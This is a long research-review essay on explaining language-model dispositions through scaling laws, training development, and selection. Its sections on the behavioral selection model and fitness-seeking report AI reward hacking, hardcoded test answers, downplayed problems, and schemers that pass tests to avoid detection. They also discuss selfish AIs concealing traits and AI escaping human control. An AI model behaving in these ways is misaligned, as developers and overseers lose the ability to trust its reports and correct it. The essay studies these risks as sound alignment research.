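The same problem can affect tests of dispositions. Suppose a model must either keep its answer or concede, and always picks the more probable option. If its probability of conceding rises from 45% to 55% on every question, the measured sycophancy rate jumps from 0 to 100%. A researcher who recorded the probabilities would have seen only a modest change, and could have predicted it.

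### How often task performance follows a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often performance on downstream tasks follows a predictable trend. A downstream task tests a model on something people might use it for, rather than measuring its loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39%) of 46 such tasks from an earlier study. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

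The trend could also depend on details that seem minor. Models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, did equally well on one test at any given loss when the researchers measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better. Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. Scores on a test of common sense changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices and differed in other parts of its setup.

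Some of these failures may be failures of measurement. One task seemed to have no trend only because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions routine. Their results don't contradict those of Ruan and colleagues, who predicted scores from other scores rather than from the loss, and on far fewer tasks. But someone who wants to forecast a new disposition doesn't know in advance whether it will be predictable.

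### Scaling laws for dispositions in 2026

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, fits a power law to the effort needed to correct an unwanted disposition, not to how common the disposition is:

burden = k · N^α

The burden is the compute needed for further training to reduce the rate of unwanted answers to a fixed target. If a developer's compute budget grows in proportion to N, the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget when the exponent α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

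Canale registered the analysis in advance and ran it on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For risky answers to questions about topics like seeking power or wealth, α was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times the compute. For false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, α was −0.05, so the compute needed hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, α was 0.89, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether it was above or below 1. Two extra runs of the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83 and removed an apparent sharp rise in the compute needed at that size.

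How common a disposition is and how hard it is to correct can follow different trends. The larger base models sided with users more often, but on the whole, correcting this tendency took no more examples than it did in the smaller models.

The exponents depend heavily on how Canale defined the target. Larger models began with fewer false answers, so they needed a smaller reduction to reach the fixed target of 10%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 (under a comparable reading of the original target) to 0.57. That exponent and the one for risky answers were also higher among the larger models than over the whole range. Canale proves that this must happen if the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. A line fitted to small models would then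 underestimate the burden for large ones.

Some effects reverse with model size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) covers methods that train a model to give consistent answers. These methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion weights, but in none of the ten runs at 70 billion. A forecast based on the smaller models would have weakly, and wrongly, predicted a reduction at the larger size.

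The point of reversal may depend on the training data. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared scores for reasoning and truthfulness across 63 base models. Below about 3.5 billion weights (a rough estimate, with a margin from 2.9 to 13.4 billion), models that reasoned better tended to be less truthful, while above that size the two improved together. Microsoft's Phi models, trained on carefully selected text, showed the same relationship at 1 billion weights as models trained on ordinary web text did at 10 billion.

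### When a fitted curve counts as a law

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which began as regularities in measurements and were explained only later. A skeptic would reply that many such regularities never become laws. According to *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026), a simple fitted curve usually matches the data it came from but soon fails outside their range, because it reflects correlations and not the structure that produces them.

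The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test that can separate the two cases. A generalization explains something if it would still hold after someone intervened to change the quantities in it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one, so the link between needle and storm fails the test. For Woodward, a generalization can explain something even if it holds under only some interventions, and the more interventions it holds under, the more it can explain.

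When researchers set the model size N and the amount of data D, the loss law predicts the resulting loss, at least within the range they have tried. Changing the training recipe is a harder test, and there the form of the law is more stable than its constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. The exponents were similar, but the best use of a given amount of compute required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite evidence that higher-quality text lowers the ideal number of tokens per weight.

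A theory that predicted the constants would extend the law to new data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derives some of the exponents mathematically and suggests that the others depend on the data only through a few broad properties, such as the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary. If so, a developer could measure those properties in a new dataset and calculate the exponent before training a model.

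Observational scaling laws are closer to a barometer, which predicts the weather without causing it. Ruan and colleagues compared existing models without changing the abilities in their formula. If a developer raised a model's benchmark scores by training it on similar questions, we would have little reason to expect its performance as an agent to improve as much. The formula can still make good forecasts for models whose developers don't do this.

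Interventions have provided little evidence about dispositions. Canale compared Qwen models that differ in depth, width and pretraining settings as well as in size, so the exponents do not isolate the effect of size. Blank and colleagues came closer to isolating one factor by changing only the number of preference pairs, but the rise in sycophancy they saw depended on where the pairs came from. A law that covered pairs from other sources would need a variable for their content, such as how often the preferred response is the more agreeable one.

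## Explaining behavior by its development during training

Developmental explanations cover what happens between the training setup and the finished model, which scaling laws leave out. They describe when a behavior appeared, what came before it, and whether it was useful at the time. Biologists have long explained animals this way, and researchers who study training have borrowed several of their ideas.

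### Four questions about one trait

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior, distinguished four questions that biologists can ask about anything an animal does. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking the same questions about AI systems. The table applies the questions to birdsong and to an assistant's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objects.

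| Question | Birdsong | Giving way to a user's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which nerves and muscles produce the song? | What inside the network turns an objection into a concession? |
| Development | How does a young bird acquire it? | At which stage of training did the tendency grow? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird reproduce? | Whom does the tendency serve, and does that keep such models in use? |
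| Evolutionary history | Which ancestral calls did it come from? | Which earlier models, data and methods did the developer reuse? |

For Olmo 3, two of the answers are partly known. The tendency grew mostly during DPO, and its history includes the Qwen model that supplied many of the preferred responses. As for function, Rahwan and colleagues point out that developers copy whatever succeeds, so a habit that users like could spread without anyone intending it. Having one of these answers doesn't remove the need for the others.

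The questions apply less clearly to machines than to birds. Rahwan and colleagues discuss commercial incentives under function, and use evolution mainly to cover the designs and data that developers inherit from earlier systems. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) instead treats incentives as the evolutionary question.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists often distinguish between the proximate and ultimate causes of behavior. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. For Mayr, the proximate causes were that the days had grown shorter and a mass of cold air had arrived. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eating bird would starve there in winter, and that the warbler had inherited an evolved genetic makeup that made it respond to such signals. Mayr thought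 biologists had often argued needlessly by offering one kind of cause as a rebuttal of the other.

When an assistant gives up a correct answer after a user objects, the proximate cause is the objection acting on the model's weights. Biderman and colleagues call training the "ultimate cause" of the structures that researchers find in models. This differs from Mayr's scheme in one respect. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains that Mayr counted an individual's development as a proximate cause. Training happens to an individual network, so it would also be proximate. But Mayr also described proximate causes as the running of a genetic program and ultimate causes as the history that produced the program. If the weights are the program, training is an ultimate cause.

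Laland and colleagues doubt that the line is sharp even in biology. For example, peahens' preferences and peacocks' tails shape each other. Reinforcement learning contains a similar loop. The model writes the responses that training then strengthens or weakens, so its current tendencies limit what training can reward. Mayr's practical advice still applies, so a researcher who finds the mechanism behind a concession has not refuted another who traces the concession to the preference data.

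### The risk of just-so stories

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that researchers who examine only a finished model are prone to just-so stories, explanations that fit the model's final state but haven't been checked against how it developed. The term comes from tales like "How the Leopard Got His Spots". Saphra gives the example of Europeans who believed for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was a gracious host honored by its guest. Without considering how the cuckoo's habit evolved, it was hard to see that the host was being duped.

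A neat pattern inside a network may be unnecessary to it, though a researcher who finds the pattern may assume otherwise. Like a trait in evolution, the pattern could be vestigial, having lost its original function as the human tailbone has. It could be a side effect that never had a function. Or it could have made a later development possible, as simple light sensing did for the complex eye.

Experiments on the finished model do not always distinguish between these cases. Switching off a neuron puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and any damage may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the neuron. Saphra therefore recommends repeating every analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work when the developer has published them.

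### How selective neurons turned out to be vestigial

The best-documented vestigial features are the neurons, mentioned earlier, that respond mainly to one category of input. In networks that classify images, researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average response to its favorite category and r is its average response to the rest. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for other images scores 0.8. A high score does not by itself show that the network uses the neuron to recognize cats.

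*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that switching off neurons in trained networks showed selectivity to be a poor guide to how much a neuron mattered. In networks trained on a standard set of small images, more selective neurons even tended to matter less.

Switching off single neurons does not show that selectivity is useless, because if several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect. The test also cannot establish whether a network has to learn selective neurons in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) avoided both problems by adding a term to the loss that penalized selectivity throughout training. The penalty made one network over 2% more accurate. In another, it cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with a drop in accuracy of about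 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse.

It was still unclear why networks develop such neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a larger network through 90 passes over its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers, though not to zero. The last layers, which output the category, stayed selective.

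Ranadive and colleagues then suppressed selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. The network was clearly less accurate when they started at the very beginning, but did about as well as an untouched network when they started after one to five passes. So the selective neurons contribute something during the first pass and are mostly dispensable afterwards. It is still unknown what they contribute, though the researchers suspect that they provide a crude shortcut, which later layers can copy while the network is still simple.

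Preventing selective neurons from developing improved performance in one of Leavitt and Morcos's networks under a milder penalty, but it did lasting harm under the strong penalty that Ranadive and colleagues applied from the start of training. Short accounts often leave out this difference. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), for example, Saphra says only that preventing these neurons from developing improves performance.

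The case partly supports Saphra's argument. Leavitt and Morcos had already shown that networks could do without much of their selectivity, without studying how it developed during training. The rise and fall of selectivity was also not enough to explain why the selective neurons exist, because a side effect with no function could follow the same pattern. The decisive evidence came from intervening at different times in training. Ranadive and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to networks trained on language.

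### Phase transitions in training

Saphra's proposal applies to any analysis of a model. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues propose a more specific program, in which researchers reconstruct a network's internal structure from the sudden changes that produced it. They call these changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. A standard example is the formation of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ms. Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms."

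Hoogland and colleagues focus on these transitions partly because they expect different networks to go through the same ones. They observe that biology depends on a similar regularity, since every mouse is unique but its organs fit together in the same way. If they are right about networks, a developmental account could apply to a whole training regime.

Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Take all the settings near a trained solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks according to

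V ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In a network with only two weights, if the loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum in every direction, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If one of the weights doesn't affect the loss, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller but the strip's only 10 times smaller.

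A low λ therefore indicates a simpler solution, one that leaves more of the weights free to vary. λ can distinguish two models with the same loss. Bayesian learning gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. *Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lowest λ. With little data, a simple but less accurate solution can be the most probable. As data accumulate, accuracy counts for more, and the most probable solution can change abruptly to a more complex one, which the theory calls a phase transition.

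Real training, by contrast, moves a single set of weights along a single path. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this difference but conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still transitions in the theory's sense, since the shape of the loss governs both. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the proposal favorably, lists this link among the theory's missing pieces. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) also questions whether λ adds anything to ordinary measures of curvature. Near a trained network, any estimate of λ depends on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, plus some corrections, so researchers would have to compute both to find out.

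The method has produced a developmental timeline for at least one small language model. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divided the model's training into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarizes. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, including ones with gaps. Next it began to form components that attend to the previous token, then induction heads, which depend on those components. The researchers could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage.

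Hoogland and colleagues noted that their program could fail because only a few important structures might form suddenly, while the model acquires everything else gradually. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It tracked internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most of the features that emerged in training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, but some then developed abruptly and others slowly, so phase transitions are probably only part of a model's history. The timeline also concerns patterns in text that are much simpler than a disposition such as sycophancy.

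### What the order of events can show

Saphra argues in Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. In one language model trained to fill in missing words, an internal representation of syntax formed just before the model improved rapidly on difficult points of grammar. This timing is evidence that the structure caused the improvement, but some other change could have produced both. The researchers therefore changed when the structure formed and, according to Biderman and colleagues, confirmed that it caused the improvement. Saphra agrees that causal claims require interventions.

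Similarly, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO, but this timing does not identify the cause. Blank and colleagues learned more about it by swapping preference pairs.

A correct account of how an ability developed can also mislead people about the finished model. Induction heads form as models become able to pick up patterns from the prompt. Biderman and colleagues cite later work showing that models rely on these heads less once they have memorized a task in their weights. Someone who knew only how the ability arose would be wrong about how the finished model performs such a task.

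### Path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the sequence of events that led to it, so that the same starting conditions could have produced a different one. Rahwan and colleagues apply the idea to whole technologies, noting that early decisions about microprocessors still influence computers today. It also applies to single training runs, where early chance events can have permanent effects.

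Saphra and several coauthors repeatedly trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalized differently. One possible explanation was that each run had become trapped in its own basin, a region of weight settings with low loss. Another was that the worse cluster consisted of slower runs that would eventually have joined the better one. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. This suggested that some runs were trapped, although others moved to the better cluster.

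In a case like this, a history can explain why one model turned out as it did without providing a law that predicts the next one. Mayr thought much of evolutionary biology was like this, since natural selection explains a great deal but seldom yields reliable predictions. One of his examples suggests a less pessimistic view. When two species of flour beetle share a container of flour, one always displaces the other. *Tribolium castaneum* wins in hot, humid conditions and *Tribolium confusum* wins in cool, dry ones, but nobody can predict the winner in conditions between the two.

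Training may follow the same pattern. In the notation B = f(R, s, x), some regimes R could produce a disposition whatever the seed s, while under others the disposition could depend on s. A process-level law could then state which regimes are of each kind and, where the seed matters, how probable each outcome is. A narrative would be needed only to explain why an individual run under a seed-dependent regime turned out as it did.

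In the opposite case, many paths lead to the same final state. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its route doesn't help explain why it is there. Ranadive and colleagues saw something similar when they suppressed selectivity for the first few passes and then stopped. The network slowly recovered over the next 20 or more passes, even though it had missed the usual early phase. If sycophancy is like this, and any model trained on certain preferences ends up equally agreeable, then the preferences explain it regardless of the order of events during training.

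Researchers could find out which case applies by restarting training from one checkpoint with several seeds. If the branches develop different dispositions, the outcome was still undecided at that checkpoint. If the branches all develop the same disposition, researchers can repeat the test from earlier checkpoints, ideally in separate runs, to see whether an early event settled the outcome or the training regime would have produced it anyway.

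## Explaining behavior by what training selects

A training history can show when a disposition grew without showing why training strengthened that disposition rather than another. Darwin explained the spread of traits in living things by their effects on survival and reproduction. Researchers have applied this kind of explanation to language models, where selection happens in two places.

Within a training run, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network produced rewarded behavior. Across generations, developers and users keep some models and drop others, and developers build the next models on the ones they kept. In the notation B = f(R, s, x), selection within a run is part of f because it happens whenever someone trains a model under the regime R. Selection across generations changes which regimes developers use next.

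### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, describes selection within a training run. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that influences the AI's actions, perhaps only in some contexts. For example, a circuit might make a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit.

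A pattern's influence is the extent to which the AI would act differently without it. One possible measure is to remove the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and compare the probabilities of each action:

influence = KL(model without the pattern ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. If removing a pattern cut the chance of conceding to a user from 60% to 20%, the pattern's influence in that context would be 0.33. A pattern is "selected" when its influence grows.

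A pattern counts as a motivation for X, or an "X-seeker", if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to X. The term is only a tool for predicting what the AI does, and it doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a human desire.

A prediction combines a pattern's fitness with a set of implicit priors. Fitness is how much the pattern's actions cause it to gain influence. The priors cover everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as habits from pretraining or the simplicity of the computation. The post compares this to Bayesian reasoning, with fitness as the evidence. The fittest pattern is therefore a strong candidate, but another may gain more influence. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

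### A coding agent with a flawed reward

To work out fitness, the post draws a causal graph of the selection process. Its example is an agent that learns to write programs, with a reward equal to the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the graph runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later effects on the world

To find a pattern's fitness, one works out which actions it would produce, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment, the period when people use the AI.

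Whether training strengthens a motivation sometimes depends on what the AI can do. Suppose an AI is motivated to increase the reward figure in a log file. If it can edit the file, doing so won't lead training to strengthen the motivation, because the training algorithm uses its own copy of the figure. If it can't, its best option is to pass more tests, and training then strengthens the motivation.

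The table uses an invented task with ten tests, one of which is wrong, and a reward model that gives up to five points.

| Motivation | Tests | Reward model | Reward | Likely behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write what the developer intended | 9 | 4 | 13 | Much the same |
| Pass the tests | 10 | 3 | 13 | Tailors programs to any visible tests |
| Pass the tests and please the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 | Follows trained habits, with unclear results on new tasks |
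| Get reward | 10 | 5 | 15 | Does whatever seems likely to score well |
| Gain power in the long run | 10 | 5 | 15 | Seeks power when an opportunity arises |

The intended motivation loses points because it doesn't produce the wrong answer that the faulty test requires. The last three rows show the post's three kinds of maximally fit motivation. One is a mixture of narrow aims, which the post calls a kludge. Reward-seekers are a type of fitness-seeker, which aims to be selected or to bring about something that closely causes selection. Schemers perform well in training because being selected would help them later achieve something they want.

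All three motivations earn 15 points, so the reward cannot favor one over another. Selection explains why the agent games the faulty test, but not which motivation is responsible. How the agent behaves once the tests are gone depends on that motivation.

The implicit priors might break the tie, but they favor different kinds of model. A single general aim may take fewer weights to represent than many narrow ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits are quicker to compute than reasoning about reward, which favors kludges. Some researchers count it in favor of schemers that a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. One reader objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. The post doesn't estimate how much each consideration matters, so it cannot use them to make a forecast.

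Behavior in current models doesn't settle the matter either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) observes that AIs routinely write the expected test answers into their programs and play down problems. It concludes that their faults increasingly resemble fitness-seeking. A kludge could produce the same faults. The December post describes a model from Anthropic's experiments that exploited flawed rewards in coding but behaved well in chat, which fits a narrow, context-dependent motivation better than a general pursuit of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

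A developer can learn more from a situation where the motivations lead to different actions. In an "honest test", the developer credibly offers high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if the developer then retrains it. A schemer, which aims to keep its influence in deployment, should refuse so that it isn't detected. Developers who discard models that fail such tests also select against reward-seekers, but may favor schemers good enough to pass.

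The model's author later acknowledged a larger omission. The model doesn't account for an AI revising its aims after reflecting on them, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Copies of an AI that share a memory could also pass ideas to one another, much as people do through culture. To the extent that either happens, a law that relates dispositions only to rewards in training would miss an important cause.

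### A toy scaling law for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, posted in March 2026, uses a mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking should win. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't:

expected reward = p · r + (1 − p) · l

Here p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, and r is their average reward. The local skill, l, is the average reward of the other attempts, which rely on habits suited to the particular task.

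The simplest rule for how selection changes p is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r − l)

Under this rule, the log-odds of p rise at the constant rate r − l if both skills stay fixed. If r is 0.9 and l is 0.6, reward-seeking takes about 15 units of time to grow from 1% of attempts to 50%, and about 31 units if it starts at 0.01%. Starting out a hundred times rarer only doubles the time, though a pattern that never occurs can't grow. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) warns that the replicator equation is an idealization that standard training updates don't follow exactly.

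In *Physics of RL*, the skills improve with practice too. Almost all early attempts use local habits, so the local skill l gets most of the practice and may catch up with the reward-seeking skill r before p has grown much. With a single kind of task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or if its own skill improves quickly enough to overtake the local one.

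Adding more kinds of task changes the odds. A habit that suits one task may be useless in another, while reasoning about what the grader wants could help in both. If reward-seeking transfers well between tasks and local skills hardly transfer at all, each new task gives reward-seeking a further advantage. The critical diversity is the smallest number of tasks at which it wins. This number goes up as the initial share p₀ goes down, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means a power law:

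critical diversity ∝ p₀^(−k)

The constant k is the steepness of the line. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in starting skill and in similarity to one another gave the same kind of relationship.

This has the form of a process-level law because it relates a disposition to the variety of training tasks and to a measurable property of the model before training. But it is derived from assumptions, not from observations of language models. The result depends mostly on the assumption about transfer, and the toy model also treats every attempt as either fully reward-seeking or not at all. Its author proposes testing the law on small language models by fine-tuning them to reason about reward at chosen rates and then training them on different numbers of tasks. Such an experiment could disprove the law, but not the general claim that training selects fit patterns.

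### Selection across generations

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that evolution will also shape AI from one generation to the next. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because companies build different models, reuse designs and data from earlier ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

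Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favor selfishness, meaning behavior that spreads an individual's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. For example, an AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better, and companies under competitive pressure will adopt agents like it. Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to outcompete altruistic ones, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

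Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many to be gentle and obedient. Selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. Humans decide which AI systems to develop and release, so for now AI is domesticated. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection.

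Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that competition limits developers' choices even if they are formally in charge, and that a developer who selects against selfishness may lose to one who doesn't. An AI that understands the selection process might also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

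The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of evolution, helps to locate the disagreement:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is a model's trait, w is its number of successors, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a successor and its parent. Suppose three models abandon correct answers at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Developers build one successor from each of the first two and two from the third. If the successors inherit the trait unchanged, the average rises from 20% to 22.5%. This rise of 2.5 points is the first term, selection. If developers also train each successor to abandon correct answers 5 percentage points less often than its parent, the average falls from 22.5% to 17.5%. This fall of 5 points is the second term, change during inheritance.

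Mutation has no foresight, so in biology the second term rarely pushes a trait toward anyone's goal, but AI developers use post-training to change traits on purpose. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that Lewontin's conditions alone don't predict selfishness or any other trait, and Hendrycks is right that the people doing the breeding may want the wrong things. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) points out that flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers demand safety. But passengers find out about crashes, while AI users may enjoy flattery without noticing that it makes the answers worse. Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

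Biologists have since joined the debate. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

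If AI escaped human control, tests run soon afterwards could mislead people about its long-term alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which selection takes many generations to change the mix of AI types, so the alignment people observe at first may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. A law about selection across generations would have to specify who or what is selecting and for how long.

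### Traits that nobody selected

Lewontin also warned against explaining too much by selection, in a famous 1979 essay with Stephen Jay Gould. They described the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. Resting a dome on such arches creates these spaces whether or not the architect wants them, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the arches were designed around them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits, inventing a use for each one, and inventing another when the first proved wrong.

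The behavioral selection model is open to the same criticism. Its author notes that its definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behavior, and regards this as an advantage because one framework can cover both habits and goals. But this breadth also means that the framework doesn't rule out any outcome. The implicit priors add to the problem because they can be used to explain away any case in which the fittest pattern doesn't win.

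Sycophancy in Olmo 3 could be a spandrel, a by-product of selection for something else, since it grew during DPO even though many of the preference pairs simply favored the stronger model's response. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this kind of by-product with a toy that lets only small balls through its holes. If all the small balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not color. Training may likewise select for some other feature of the stronger model's responses and increase sycophancy as a side effect.

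Researchers can test whether training selected for a trait more directly than biologists can usually test whether evolution did, because developers can save every response and its reward, while nobody recorded which ancestral birds left more offspring. If concessions earned more reward than otherwise similar responses, training selected for them. If they earned no more and the disposition to concede still grew, it is probably a by-product. Researchers could also penalize the trait throughout training and see whether anything else gets worse, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selective neurons.

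The objection is a bigger problem for explanations by selection than for laws of training. Spandrels are by-products, but they appear under every dome on rounded arches. A by-product of training could depend just as reliably on the model's architecture or data, but the law would have to refer to that cause instead of the reward.

### Whether evolved traits can obey laws

In 1995, the philosopher John Beatty raised a deeper objection, that biology has no laws of its own. He argued that generalizations about living things either follow from mathematics, physics and chemistry or describe what evolution happened to produce. Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of reaching the offspring is of the second kind. Evolution produced the mechanism behind it, some genes already break the rule, and evolution could change it further.

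In its weaker form, this contingency means that a generalization fails when conditions change. "Chat assistants flatter their users" is contingent in this way because it depends on how companies currently train and choose their models. A process-level law avoids the problem by including the conditions. Sober similarly replied to Beatty that if a generalization holds only because of certain earlier conditions, the statement that those conditions lead to it may still be a law.

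In the stronger form, the same conditions and selection pressures can lead to different results. African rhinoceroses have two horns and Indian ones have one, though both arrangements may serve equally well for defense. Similarly, training could produce any of the three motivations that score 15 points in the coding example. The paper on the behavioral selection model describes a case in which early luck decides the outcome. An AI tries a reward hack, receives a few penalties and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. The paper concedes that if training often works like this, the model won't be much help in predicting motivations.

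Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026) illustrates how such differences could arise. Training reinforces strategies that a model happens to try early, so the model tries them more often and training reinforces them further. The final solution can therefore depend heavily on where the model started. Some of this dependence is predictable, because pretraining and fine-tuning affect which strategies a model tries first. A law about reinforcement learning could include the frequency of each strategy at the starting checkpoint, as *Physics of RL* does with p₀. It would then attribute only the differences between runs from the same checkpoint to chance.

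## The case for studying finished models and their characters

The simplest reason to study finished models is that customers will use one particular set of weights, and any harm will come from it. A law of training can treat the differences between runs as chance, but a company about to release a model has to worry about the run that produced it. Some researchers also study finished models because they think the best explanations of behavior refer to the character a model plays, or to mechanisms inside it that recur in other models.

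### Laws and single cases

The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, from idiographic research, which describes a single case. One discipline can do both. In medicine, researchers compare thousands of patients to learn what a drug does, and a doctor examines one patient before prescribing it.

The case for studying language models individually is that an average across models may describe none of them. Suppose half the models from some training regime abandon 10% of their correct answers when challenged and the other half abandon 50%. The average, 30%, is wrong for every model, but a developer could find out which kind it has by testing its model on a few hundred prompts. The average may also be a poor first guess about a released model, because developers tend to release the best of several runs.

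This argument is strongest for dispositions that are easy to test. When a test looks for a hidden flaw, its result for an individual model can be hard for a developer to interpret without knowing how often the training regime produces that flaw. Suppose a test detects 90% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound ones. If 1% of models from the regime have the flaw, a model that sets off the alarm has a 15% chance of being flawed. If 20% have it, the chance is 82%.

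Individual models do seem to have stable peculiarities. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight assistants rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how moral each word is. They divided every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The "word" part is what the models' ratings have in common, and it made up 32.1% of the variation on average. The "model" part is a model's general tendency, such as rating everything high. The "word × model" part is what is peculiar to one model's rating of one word. It made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly people associate it with a gender. A model's peculiarities on one scale also matched its peculiarities on the other scales better than they matched those of other models.

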